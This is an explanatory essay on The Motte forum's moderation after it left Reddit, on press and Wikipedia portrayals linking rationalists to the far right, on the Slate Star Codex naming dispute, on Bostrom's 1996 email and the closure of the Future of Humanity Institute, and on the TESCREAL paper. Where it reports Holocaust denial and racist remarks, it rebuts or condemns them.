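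In a 2023 discussion on The Motte, a moderator put the site's budget at about $200 a month, plus whatever time ZorbaTHut could take from work and family. Other volunteers wrote code. The forum accepted donations, but a long-time reader had never heard of this, and ZorbaTHut had not found a way to ask for them that worked without annoying people. The forum had no advertisers for critics to contact, which gave it some protection.

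### A decision to leave Holocaust denial up

Soon after the launch, users reported an account that was sending unpleasant private messages under a name that called for violence against Black people, and a moderator dealt with it. But in early 2023, the moderators left up comments by a regular user of The Motte who argued that the Nazis had no plan to exterminate the Jews and that there were no gas chambers. Overwhelming evidence shows that both claims are false.

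The decision to allow the comments followed from the forum's rules, since the user stated the claims openly, was fairly polite and offered what looked like evidence. When the user referred to the moderators' "token denunciations", one moderator replied that there was nothing token about denouncing Holocaust deniers. That moderator tolerated the comments out of belief in the forum's purpose and because they illustrated a denier's tactics.

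Other users answered in detail. One cited the minutes of the Wannsee conference, the 1942 meeting at which Nazi officials coordinated what they called the "Final Solution". According to the minutes, the officials expected many Jews sent to forced labour to die, and wanted the survivors "treated" so that they could not rebuild a Jewish population. Another user gave the example of the Polish city of Łódź, where more than 200,000 Jews had lived before the German invasion and fewer than 10,000 survived the war. This user asked whether the denier would bet, at even odds, that at least half the Jews in a ghetto picked at random from a list of 278 had survived.

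The open-discussion norms produced good rebuttals but did not end the argument. One opponent complained that the denier made dozens of claims that only an expert could check, ignored the answers and repeated the claims elsewhere. The denier complained that people demanded more evidence and then objected when they got it.

Meskhout's theory about trolls does not apply to someone like this, because a person devoted to one cause does not get bored the way a troll does. The people who answer eventually get bored instead. One user, who said they did not mind the views themselves, was so tired of the subject that they proposed a quota for discussions of Jews.

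The rules were written for single comments, but much of the damage came from repetition. In mid-2023 ZorbaTHut suggested restricting people who posted over and over about one subject, arguing that they were preaching rather than discussing. Moderators could then deal with a persistent Holocaust denier without ruling on the denier's claims. The same restriction would apply to someone who posted obsessively about parking regulations.

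### How volunteers' ratings feed moderation

Zorba also built a system that lets ordinary users help the moderators. By mid-2023 it worked roughly like this:

1. About once a day, the site shows a user a banner with the words "The Motte Needs You".
2. A user who clicks on it reads some comments and decides what should happen to each. The choices listed on The Motte range from leaving the comment alone to banning its author permanently.
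3. The software compares the user's choices with the moderators' own decisions.
4. It gives more weight to users who usually agree with the moderators, and throws out the votes of those who do not.
5. When somebody has reported a comment, the moderators see the volunteers' overall verdict next to it as a suggestion. They do not see individual votes.
6. A moderator makes the decision.

Zorba wanted the system to eventually make some decisions automatically, which would reduce the moderators' workload and might make moderation more consistent. Some of the most reliable volunteers never commented.

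One user asked to see how often they agreed with the moderators. Zorba did not want to show this in detail, because a person could vote honestly until the system gave them influence, then use it to promote attacks on a group they hated. Another user predicted that people who downvoted whatever they disliked would behave no better as volunteers. Zorba replied that the software would discard their votes.

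That answers the objection, but it also means the system measures only agreement with the moderators. They can use it to save time, but not to find their own mistakes. If they were too lenient towards one kind of comment, for example, a volunteer who kept objecting would lose influence.

Ordinary upvotes and downvotes are separate, and a moderator admitted that the site probably had them only because they came with the software. Votes still have some effect, because comments by new users and users with very low scores stay hidden until a moderator approves them. A moderator said that the filter was lenient and mostly caught spam, and that users gave far more upvotes than downvotes. One user replied that even civil comments in favour of social justice politics would generally get more downvotes than upvotes. If so, left-wing newcomers would stay subject to the filter for longer than right-wing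 ones.

### What happened to other communities that moved

When the new site opened, a user warned on The Motte that nobody would move unless the moderators closed the old forum or made it useless. Otherwise, the user expected a shrinking group of "ever witchier witches", meaning people with ever more extreme views. The best evidence on this is *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020), which stud
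ies r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their failure to find a partner. Reddit stopped most users from posting on r/The_Donald in February 2020 and banned r/Incels in November 2017. Both communities moved to their own websites.

The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to daily activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side, when activity was erratic. The gap between the lines at the date of the move is their estimate of its immediate effect. The table gives that gap as a share of the average before the move.

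| Daily measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New users | −30% | −150% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured the drop from where the first line was heading. r/Incels had been growing quickly, so that point was well above the earlier average.

Posts per user rose mainly because casual users had stayed behind, rather than because the move had made people more committed. The researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites and found 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had already been much more active than average on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

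The researchers also measured toxicity, using software that scores how rude or unreasonable a post is likely to seem. Among matched users from r/The_Donald who had posted something toxic both before and after the move, the toxic share of posts rose by about a third. The share did not change significantly for r/Incels. The police killing of George Floyd caused a surge of posts near the end of the r/The_Donald data, but the increase in toxicity remained when the researchers excluded that period.

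Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the drop in activity partly to losing Reddit's audience, who can easily come across a forum while browsing others. The Motte lost that audience too, even though it left by choice. Its moderators could prepare the new site in advance and ended the weekly Reddit thread themselves, so they probably kept more of their regular users than a forum that Reddit closes without warning. But they had no replacement for the newcomers who used to find The Motte through Reddit.

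The findings on toxicity are much less useful here. They came from only one of the two communities. The researchers also linked them to the loss of Reddit's moderation, but The Motte's moderators were stricter about manners than Reddit was. The software would also miss the change that The Motte's critics feared most, because a polite comment denying the Holocaust may score as less toxic than an angry reply to it.

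### The Motte's politics since the move

Meskhout reported that a survey had found the "modal user" to be a libertarian who had voted for Hillary Clinton. This is weak evidence of political balance, because the most common type of user can be a small minority if a survey divides people into many types. He was also writing within weeks of the forum's move from Reddit, so the survey describes the forum before the move.

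Users disagreed about what had happened since. In early 2023 one thought that The Motte had been an echo chamber in 2020 and early 2021 but had improved once people grew tired of arguing about Covid and Trump. A self-described centrist didn't find the new site one-sided, and another user said that well-argued left-wing comments got a good reception. Someone else complained on The Motte about a growing number of newcomers with fringe, often right-wing opinions. This user objected less to their opinions than to their refusal to change their minds or provide evidence.

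In a discussion on The Motte from around early 2025, a user listed the centre-left moderators Meskhout and TracingWoodgrains among those who had quit, and said the experiment in civil discussion there had mostly failed. Another user, who had found the forum through rDrama and had read little of Alexander's work, called TracingWoodgrains a "naked partisan". Others corrected several mistakes about Alexander's views, but the exchange shows that some members had not come from Alexander's blog, whose norms the forum was meant to preserve.

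The Motte probably shifted right between 2019 and 2025, although nobody seems to have run comparable surveys before and after it left Reddit. Some of the change came before it left, since users were already describing an echo chamber in 2020. Leaving probably added to the shift, because people on the left could say what they liked on Reddit and had less reason to follow the forum to an obscure website.

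### The site in 2026

The Motte was still running its weekly thread in spring 2026, as *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 30, 2026* (2026) shows. A comment in *Culture War Roundup for the week of November 10, 2025* (2025) was number 384,689, and one posted on the site in June 2026 was number 456,393. If the site numbers comments in order, users wrote about 71,700 comments across the site in that time, or roughly 2,200 a week.

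That figure covers the whole site and is about half what the culture war thread alone received in early 2019. The move may not have caused the decline. A user in the launch thread thought the weekly threads were "as active as ever", so much of the loss may have come later. But the site has kept running for four years, while Ovarit, a feminist site that began after Reddit banned another forum in 2020, announced in April 2025 that it was closing.

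In February 2026 The Motte was down long enough that a user asked if somebody had attacked it. Zorba replied on the site that traffic was rising, largely because of bots. He had started using a language model to help with the code, and thought it was better than he was at fixing this kind of problem.

The Motte's users left Reddit to escape its control, and some now want the site to grow into an alternative to Reddit, with separate forums for other subjects. The moderator naraburns supported the idea in 2026 and suggested that the non-political forums could send political arguments to the culture war thread, as r/slatestarcodex once did. naraburns also pointed out that The Motte was in effect a business with a single owner, and that a larger site might cope better with publicity as a registered charity with a board of trustees.

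## How journalists and critics linked the forums to the far right, 2013–2021

Few people outside the community read The Motte or the thread it replaced. Those who heard that rationalists were linked to the far right mostly heard it from journalists, a few hostile books and essays, and Wikipedia. These writers often drew on one another, so a claim could be cited many times with very little evidence to support it.

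### TechCrunch and Breitbart

In *Geeks for Monarchy* (2013), an article on the technology news site TechCrunch, Klint Finley mentioned LessWrong in one sentence, telling readers they might have come across neoreactionaries there, or on the programmers' forum Hacker News, trading obscure remarks about Moldbug and the Cathedral. Malcolm Pollack responded to the article in November 2013 with *Ready For Prime Time?*, a blog post sympathetic to neoreaction. He wrote that the movement had only lately begun to attract "glimmers of mainstream attention".

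That was accurate, and Finley did not suggest that other LessWrong users agreed with them. He quoted Alexander as a critic of neoreaction, and Alexander wrote four of the ten items on Finley's reading list against the movement.

Finley also reported that the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had backed the AI safety institute MIRI, where the neoreactionary Michael Anissimov had been media director. Thiel had also given a fellowship to a co-founder of Yarvin's software company. Finley inferred only that a certain set of ideas was spreading among startups, and wrote in TechCrunch that he was "not actually suggesting that there's a conspiracy". He called neoreaction itself an extreme minority position.

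Finley was too generous in guessing that Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who had given a speech about leaving existing countries behind, would find neoreactionary views repulsive. Srinivasan and Yarvin were emailing each other about Finley's article. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Srinivasan had said they could not let that kind of story gain traction. According to Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021), he proposed using the Dark Enlightenment's followers against reporters, and the *Times* had given its best discovery too little prominence. The emails connect Yarvin to a prominent investor, but they are not evidence about LessWrong.

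In 2016 the right-wing news site Breitbart published a guide by Milo Yiannopoulos and Allum Bokhari to the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that had grown up online. They claimed that neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". They wrote that LessWrong had urged its members to think like machines and ignore other people's feelings, which naturally produced heretics. Neoreaction cannot have begun on LessWrong, because Yarvin started his blog in 2007 and LessWrong opened in 2009.

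The guide was friendly to neoreactionaries and presented them as fearsomely intelligent. Its story was therefore useful to both admirers of neoreaction and enemies of the rationalists. One LessWrong user joked bitterly that Wikipedia would later treat the guide as a reliable source.

### Critics on the left

Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic with a humanities background, raised money in 2016 for a book called *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. The title refers to "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment about a vengeful AI. Yudkowsky had banned the thought experiment from LessWrong in 2010, and some people took the title as an accusation against him. Sandifer replied in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he was not a neoreactionary and had been openly hostile to the movement's worst beliefs. She considered him a crackpot, but said she needed someone in the book who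 wasn't evil.

Sandifer did think that rationalists and neoreactionaries overlapped "somewhat heavily". Most of her evidence was about individuals. Anissimov had named his blog after LessWrong, Yarvin had commented on Overcoming Bias, and Thiel had given money to both Yarvin and Yudkowsky. Alexander had written both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and a rebuttal, and Nick Land had put a character called Alex Scott in a novella. She also mentioned that Yarvin had written about Yudkowsky, although to reject him.

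These links show that the two groups knew each other's work, but they are little evidence of what thousands of ordinary users believed. For that, Sandifer relied on former members who remembered a "significant chunk" of LessWrong as vocally neoreactionary. But in the surveys, neoreactionaries made up about 3% or less of those who chose a political label. There was better support for her claim that LessWrong's users were more willing than most people to take such ideas seriously.

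In *The Silicon Ideology* (2016), Josephine Armistead described neoreaction as a new kind of fascism with two poles, an "academic" one and an "alt-right" one on sites such as 4chan. She put LessWrong in the academic pole, with the blogs of Yarvin, Land and Anissimov, and called it an "incubation centre" where neoreactionary ideas had developed for years. She also argued that LessWrong's goals were compatible with those of neoreaction, because its users hoped for a friendly superintelligent AI that would rule humanity for its own good.

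Armistead quoted no discussion from LessWrong and gave no figures for its users. Only one of the five works in her bibliography, a 2014 article by the journalist Corey Pein, was about neoreaction. Her argument about compatible goals is more interesting, since neither a ruling AI nor Yarvin's chief executive would be elected. But people can expect a machine to become that powerful, and want it to be benevolent, without wanting any person to rule unopposed.

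She also recommended publishing neoreactionaries' personal details (doxxing) and making sure they lost money and social standing. Alexander was not a neoreactionary, but many people called him one, so a proposal like this gave him some reason to keep his surname private.

In 2019 the cultural theorist Ana Teixeira Pinto also placed LessWrong within a new form of fascist ideology, in an article for the art journal *Third Text*. Her argument concerns what two sets of ideas have in common, not how many people hold both. Surveys therefore cannot settle it, and it is not evidence that LessWrong turned anyone into a fascist.

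### The Wikipedia dispute

In the 2024 essay *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains blamed David Gerard for much of the forums' association with the far right. Gerard had been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004. He also helped run RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience and the far right, and posted on SneerClub. TracingWoodgrains, a former moderator of The Motte, admitted to being a close onlooker with strong opinions.

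Wikipedia does not let editors cite their own research. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard got around the rule like this:

1. In 2014 he added LessWrong to RationalWiki's article on neoreaction, using Anissimov's former job as the connection.
2. He spent six months helping Sandifer to research, edit and publicise her book. She thanked him in it for pointing her to sources.
3. In 2016 he stopped another editor from removing neoreaction from Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. The editor then tried to list subjects that users discussed more often, and Gerard demanded reliable sources for them.
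4. When someone objected that neoreaction was unpopular on the site, he added a survey in which fewer than 2% of users had chosen it.
5. Adam Riggio, another member of Sandifer's circle, published an essay about her book, and Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia.
6. Over the next few years he gave neoreaction its own section, deleted the survey, and added citations to Breitbart's guide and to the German newspaper *FAZ*.

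In 2019 an editor called PDVk deleted the section, arguing that its sources had all taken the claim from earlier versions of the Wikipedia page or from RationalWiki. Gerard asked for help on a noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed.

Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so anyone can check what Gerard added and removed. The journalists' sources are harder to establish. TracingWoodgrains guessed that Breitbart and *FAZ* had relied on Gerard's articles, but Yiannopoulos could not remember, and *FAZ* no longer had its notes.

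Gerard declined to answer TracingWoodgrains, saying it would not be a productive use of his time. On Wikipedia he had argued that editors should repeat what reliable sources report. If those sources referred to him, he said, that made him an expert on the subject. He also denied that he and his opponents were equally biased, because he saw them as advocates for a fringe movement.

He knew LessWrong well and had written more than 3,000 comments there. For years he liked the site and its users, but the discussions of race and IQ repelled him, and he stopped going to meetups after somebody raised the subject at one. His low opinion of the site was probably sincere, but he exaggerated the link by deleting the only figure showing how small the group was while keeping a whole section about it.

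Gerard did not create the association, however. Finley's article appeared before any of the edits on the list, and newcomers in LessWrong's 2014 thread had already heard the site described as neoreactionary. When TracingWoodgrains reposted the essay on the EA Forum, one reader thanked him for the work but thought he had understated the connection, citing Manifest, a 2024 conference, and Yarvin's party after it. Those events are evidence about 2024 and do not justify what Gerard did to the article years earlier.

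### The surname and the deleted blog

In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, began work on an article about Slate Star Codex. He told Alexander that he was interested in the blog's early warnings about Covid. Aaronson recounted in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that the article would be positive, but that the newspaper's policy required it to print Alexander's real surname.

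Alexander did not want his psychiatric patients reading his opinions on everything, and he was afraid of stalkers. In June he deleted the blog and posted a protest in its place, which by his count 513,000 people read. About 8,000 signed a petition asking the newspaper to leave out his surname.

Some of Alexander's allies were uneasy. In *Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection*, an EA Forum discussion, one effective altruist was disturbed that the community was defending Alexander, who in the poster's view had given white supremacists a platform. The poster also put "doxing" in scare quotes. Someone replied that the *Times* had routinely let other people remain anonymous, and that publishing Alexander's name would be wrong whatever it was called.

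In July *The New Yorker* published a long article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media*, which described how Srinivasan and other technology investors had adopted Alexander as "a mascot and a martyr" in their quarrel with the press. Lewis-Kraus also explained why they admired the blog, which people in the industry often cited as proof that strangers could argue politely online. The economist David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the article reasonably fair and noted that it did not give Alexander's surname.

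Metz defended his decision four years later to the blogger Zack M. Davis in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD (2024). He said that Alexander was influential enough to write about, and that a newspaper should withhold facts about such a person only for a very good reason, such as real danger. He also said that he had found Alexander's name in less than five minutes, and that if revealing it broke the ethics of psychiatry, that was Alexander's problem.

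Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* acknowledged that the name was easy to find, while criticising the newspaper. But a commenter on the interview pointed out that patients would start from their doctor's surname, which they already knew. Alexander feared that searching for it would lead them to the blog, and an article in the *Times* would make that much more likely. Another commenter noted that newspapers write about the actor Charlie Sheen without mentioning that his legal name is Carlos Estévez. Metz gave a good reason to write about Alexander, but *The New Yorker* had already done so without using his surname.

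Over the following months, Alexander made himself less vulnerable by leaving his job and taking some security precautions. He then published his own name when he returned to blogging in January 2021. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February.

### Which facts people disputed

Metz argued that the blog was "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". He wrote that people in the technology industry read it, and that the voices there included white supremacists and neo-fascists. Alexander, Aaronson and others objected strongly. *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, pointed out that the two sides were often arguing about different questions. For instance, whether Metz should have printed Alexander's surname has no bearing on whether he described the blog accurately.

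Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz and was disappointed with the resulting article. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), he listed 14 complaints but did not accuse Metz of making any false statements. He thought Metz had insinuated bad motives by choosing certain words and leaving out context. The table covers five of the most disputed passages.

| What Metz wrote | Did critics dispute the fact? | Their objection |
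|---|---|---|
| The blog "vanished" when he approached Alexander | No | Alexander had publicly explained why he deleted it |
| Alexander "aligned himself" with Charles Murray in one post | Only the wording | The post was about class and poverty, not race |
| Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort | No | He meant particular people whom he accused of bullying, and he had since crossed the sentence out |
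| Alexander's list of recommended blogs once included Nick Land's | No | According to Aaronson, this was before Land became a neoreactionary |
| The journalist Kelsey Piper felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair | Yes | Piper said she had asked Metz to check the critics' claim against data |

Aaronson's defence of the link to Land does not fit the dates. Land began his essays on the Dark Enlightenment in 2012, before Alexander launched Slate Star Codex in February 2013.

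The passage about Murray caused the most anger. Metz wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Murray in one post, then added that in another Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people are "genetically less intelligent than white people". Each statement is defensible alone, but together they imply that Alexander had endorsed the belief, which he had not done in either post.

But Alexander also made his agreement with Murray sound more innocent than it was. He summed it up as a shared view that poverty is bad, although the paragraph he quoted from the old post is about heredity and class. In it he doubted that a 55-year-old Kentucky truck driver could learn to program, said that neither he nor Murray would attribute all class differences to heredity, and supported a basic income as the remedy. So the two men did agree on something about heredity, though not about race. Judging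 by the 2014 email, the impression Metz gave may still have been close to Alexander's private opinion.

Metz told Davis that what he wrote was true and that he had a great deal of reporting behind it that was not in the article. He said that Alexander and the community often danced around the subject of race and IQ. That may well be right, but readers could judge only what he printed, and he should have used any better evidence he had than the two posts.

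The clearest factual dispute is Piper's complaint about how Metz described their conversation. According to Metz, she wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper recalled a narrower conversation about whether Slate Star Codex led its readers into right-wing extremism, in which she suggested that he look at the blog's annual surveys, surveys of other groups and traffic to right-wing sites. Metz replied that he had checked everything with her and that she objected only after publication.

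Her suggestion was good. A blog's commenters could "include" three white supremacists or three thousand, and Alexander's surveys would have given readers some idea of the scale.

Alexander believed that the newspaper had misrepresented him to punish him for protesting. His only evidence was that unnamed people had warned him to expect it. A more ordinary explanation is that Metz also listened to Alexander's critics. One of them, Gerard, boasted that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and had encouraged him to use Alexander's surname, though he was disappointed that the article was so mild.

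Gerard then went back to Wikipedia and argued that no published reply to the *Times* came from a source reliable enough to cite. This time other editors objected to his conflict of interest and voted to ban him from editing about Alexander.

### The readers in Silicon Valley

Metz named several powerful readers of the blog. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, told him that it was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, had endorsed it, and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, read it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter.

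The economics writer Noah Smith tested the idea that the blog had shaped the industry. In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021), he took the roughly 8,000 people who answered Alexander's 2020 survey and assumed that the true readership was four times as large. Even if all 32,000 worked in technology in the San Francisco Bay Area, they would make up only 8.3% of its 387,000 technology workers. About 40% of readers worked with computers, which lowers the share to 3.3%. Smith added that the internet industry gave 92% of its 2020 political donations to Democrats.

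These figures show that the blog did not turn the industry to the right. They are weaker evidence against what Metz wrote, because he was interested in a few powerful people, and Smith accepted that Altman and Graham were big fans. Smith also thought Alexander should have banned the Nazis from his comments long before.

Matthew Yglesias's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, in Slow Boring, accused Metz of wrongly reasoning that Silicon Valley was full of racism and sexism because influential people read the blog and it contained views on race and gender that progressives dislike. Metz never stated that conclusion. In Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, the technology journalist Eric Newcomer agreed with much of what Yglesias and Smith had written but thought it conflicted with Metz's article less than they supposed. Metz had shown that powerful people read Alexander, but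 not that the blog had changed their politics.

Metz also wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, believed "like the Rationalists" that AI could turn against humanity, and felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. This links them to rationalists through a shared belief, but does not show that they read the blog or held any view about race. Aaronson complained that the wording made a concern for safety sound sinister. He also objected that Metz had called Yudkowsky a "self-described AI researcher" without mentioning that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credited him with a central role in AI safety.

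Aaronson doubted that the article would do lasting harm, and nobody has identified a grant or a job in AI safety that was lost because of it. But it left some rationalists wary of reporters, especially Metz. Davis met Metz in February 2024 at a protest calling for a pause in AI development, and told him that people Davis knew advised against talking to journalists. When Davis mentioned the meeting to others, some said that journalists in general were fine but that Metz was unusually hostile. One reader of their interview feared that Davis had only taught Metz how to attack AI safety more effectively. Davis (2025) reported in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* that by August 2025 Metz was writing a book about the movement's influence on the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Davis was still emailing him to explain what rationalists believed.

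## Bostrom's email and the break with AI ethics researchers, 2022–2024

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, did as much as anyone to make the risk from AI a respectable subject. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised his bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group that studied threats to humanity's survival, in 2005. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits its staff with helping to found Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's forerunner. When an old email Bostrom had written about race became public in January 2023, critics could connect the race-and-IQ debate to one of the founders of AI safety.

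### The 1996 email and the 2023 apology

Bostrom was a 23-year-old student when he sent the email to the Extropians list, an unmoderated forum for enthusiasts of future technology, in a thread about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that a correct statement appealed to him more if it sounded repugnant. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he thought was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people or want anyone to treat them badly. According to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he had begun to doubt that speaking like that would succeed with most people. He illustrated what they would hear instead with a hateful sentence containing a racial slur.

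Rationalists later taught one another to judge a claim separately from its consequences. Bostrom had gone further and counted a sentence's offensiveness in its favour.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left Bostrom's intellectual circle and become a fierce critic of it, found the email. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published the message himself with *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023. He said he wanted to get ahead of a smear campaign. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and wrote that he had apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it.

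He also wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now". That is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he said he believed the sentence and explained why. Perhaps he meant only that he had never hated Black people. In the apology, he attributed some disparities in cognitive capacity to unequal schooling, nutrition and health care, but he never said plainly that the sentence was false.

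Bostrom wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups was not his field, that he had no particular interest in it, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more. This is defensible as a summary of the science, since nobody has measured such a contribution. But he had once asserted the conclusion, and readers wanted to know if he had changed his mind. Some may also have doubted his lack of interest because he had co-written a 2014 paper on selecting embryos for intelligence, although that paper was not about differences between races.

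Bostrom then rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including some uses that would enhance a healthy child.

### The split among effective altruists

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, condemned Bostrom's words in a short statement and said that all people count equally. The movement's members were less united. EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* lists several posts and a discussion thread that drew 211 comments. Habiba Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, which was critical, scored 231 points, well above the others at the top of the list.

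Banu wrote that she found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard, and that she would be upset to belong to a community that did not conduct them with empathy and rigour. One commenter on her post wanted no such debates in the movement's venues, saying they did nothing for its mission and would make Black people unwelcome. Another replied that the real question was whether Bostrom had to "lie about his view of an ambiguous evidence base" over something he had written 25 years earlier. The person who posted *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* suspected that Bostrom still held the old views to some degree, and thought the apology's passage on genetics sounded like a dog-whistle.

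Bostrom's defenders read the passage on genetics as an answer to a factual question, so they cared about whether it was honest. His critics read it as part of an apology, and could not see how it helped anyone he had insulted. The critics had the better case about the apology, because he had chosen the subject and the occasion himself. But if he had left genetics out, somebody would soon have asked whether he still believed the email's factual claim.

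### Oxford's inquiry and the closure of the institute

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. On 10 August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He returned to his duties and added an excerpt from the findings to the apology on his website.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) eight months later, on 16 April 2024. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that when he asked whether the email had anything to do with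 it, the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted this account, but its public statement gave no specific reason.

Former staff described years of conflict over administration. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", according to the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. FHI had also made trouble for itself. One former employee wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which reached the faculty, he said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research before relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute,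 which worked on similar questions in the same faculty but published in a more conventional academic style, survived FHI's closure.

The email cannot have started this conflict, because the freeze began more than two years before it became public. It may have hastened FHI's closure. Staff were trying to save the institute by moving it to another department or out of the university, and for much of 2023 they could not talk to their director. Ough also reports that the controversy further damaged FHI's reputation. But nobody has produced evidence that the faculty would have kept FHI open without the controversy.

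Press coverage could easily have led readers to think that the eugenics accusation caused the closure. Cherwell's article was headlined *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, although Bostrom and Sandberg both blamed the bureaucracy. AI safety lost its most prominent home at an old university, but by then the Centre for the Governance of AI had split off from FHI, and many former FHI researchers worked at AI companies and think tanks.

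### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

In April 2024, the month FHI closed, Torres and Timnit Gebru published a paper that placed Bostrom in a much larger story. Gebru is a computer scientist and a leading figure in AI ethics, which studies present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and the abuse of workers. By her account, Google fired her for raising concerns about large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

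In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which appeared in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They traced the goal to seven ideologies, whose initials form the acronym. Torres had explained it at a public event in 2023, recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

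| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically improve their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
| Cosmism (in its modern form) | Humanity's successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
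| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | The effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else |

Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the paper's reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. The first eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children.
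2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which aimed to go beyond the best possible human and create something better.
3. Genetic engineering later made it possible, in theory, to improve people within one generation. This produced a second wave of eugenics that relied on technology and individual choice.
4. The seven ideologies belong to that second wave. They share ancestors and members, expect either utopia or extinction, and still contain the racism, ableism and obsession with IQ of the first wave.
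5. Billionaires who hold these ideologies, or share their vision of the future, have paid for much of the work on AGI, because they see it as the way to utopia.
6. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic project. It harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, but argue that the views drive the race to build it. They recommend that researchers instead build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and many AI safety researchers share the concern behind it.

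### From ancestry to present beliefs

The early history that Gebru and Torres give is mostly sound. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent British eugenicist. But the origin of an idea does not settle what its followers believe now, so Gebru and Torres have to show that the objectionable part survived. Galton also developed statistical correlation, and nobody thinks a medical researcher who uses it is practising eugenics.

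Some of Gebru and Torres's best evidence comes from Bostrom. His 2002 paper on existential risks discussed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic fear that the species will become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. He thought the process was too slow to matter, but the idea came directly from the tradition that Gebru and Torres describe. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected this discussion to the email in 2023. Gebru and Torres also cite statements by other leading figures and support for Charles Murray.

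This shows that some influential people held such views. Torres went further at the Truthdig event, saying that discriminatory attitudes "pop up everywhere" in these movements once you look for them. A collection of quotations cannot show that, because anyone who searched thirty years of mailing lists and blogs for the worst remarks would find some in almost any movement. A fairer test would compare the attitudes of ordinary members with those of other people of similar age and education.

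The ideologies are also linked to the AI companies. Musk and Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind. Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and soon afterwards he helped found OpenAI. These ideas helped start the race, but they may not be what keeps it going. Google and Microsoft would want a machine that could do most office work even if transhumanism had never existed.

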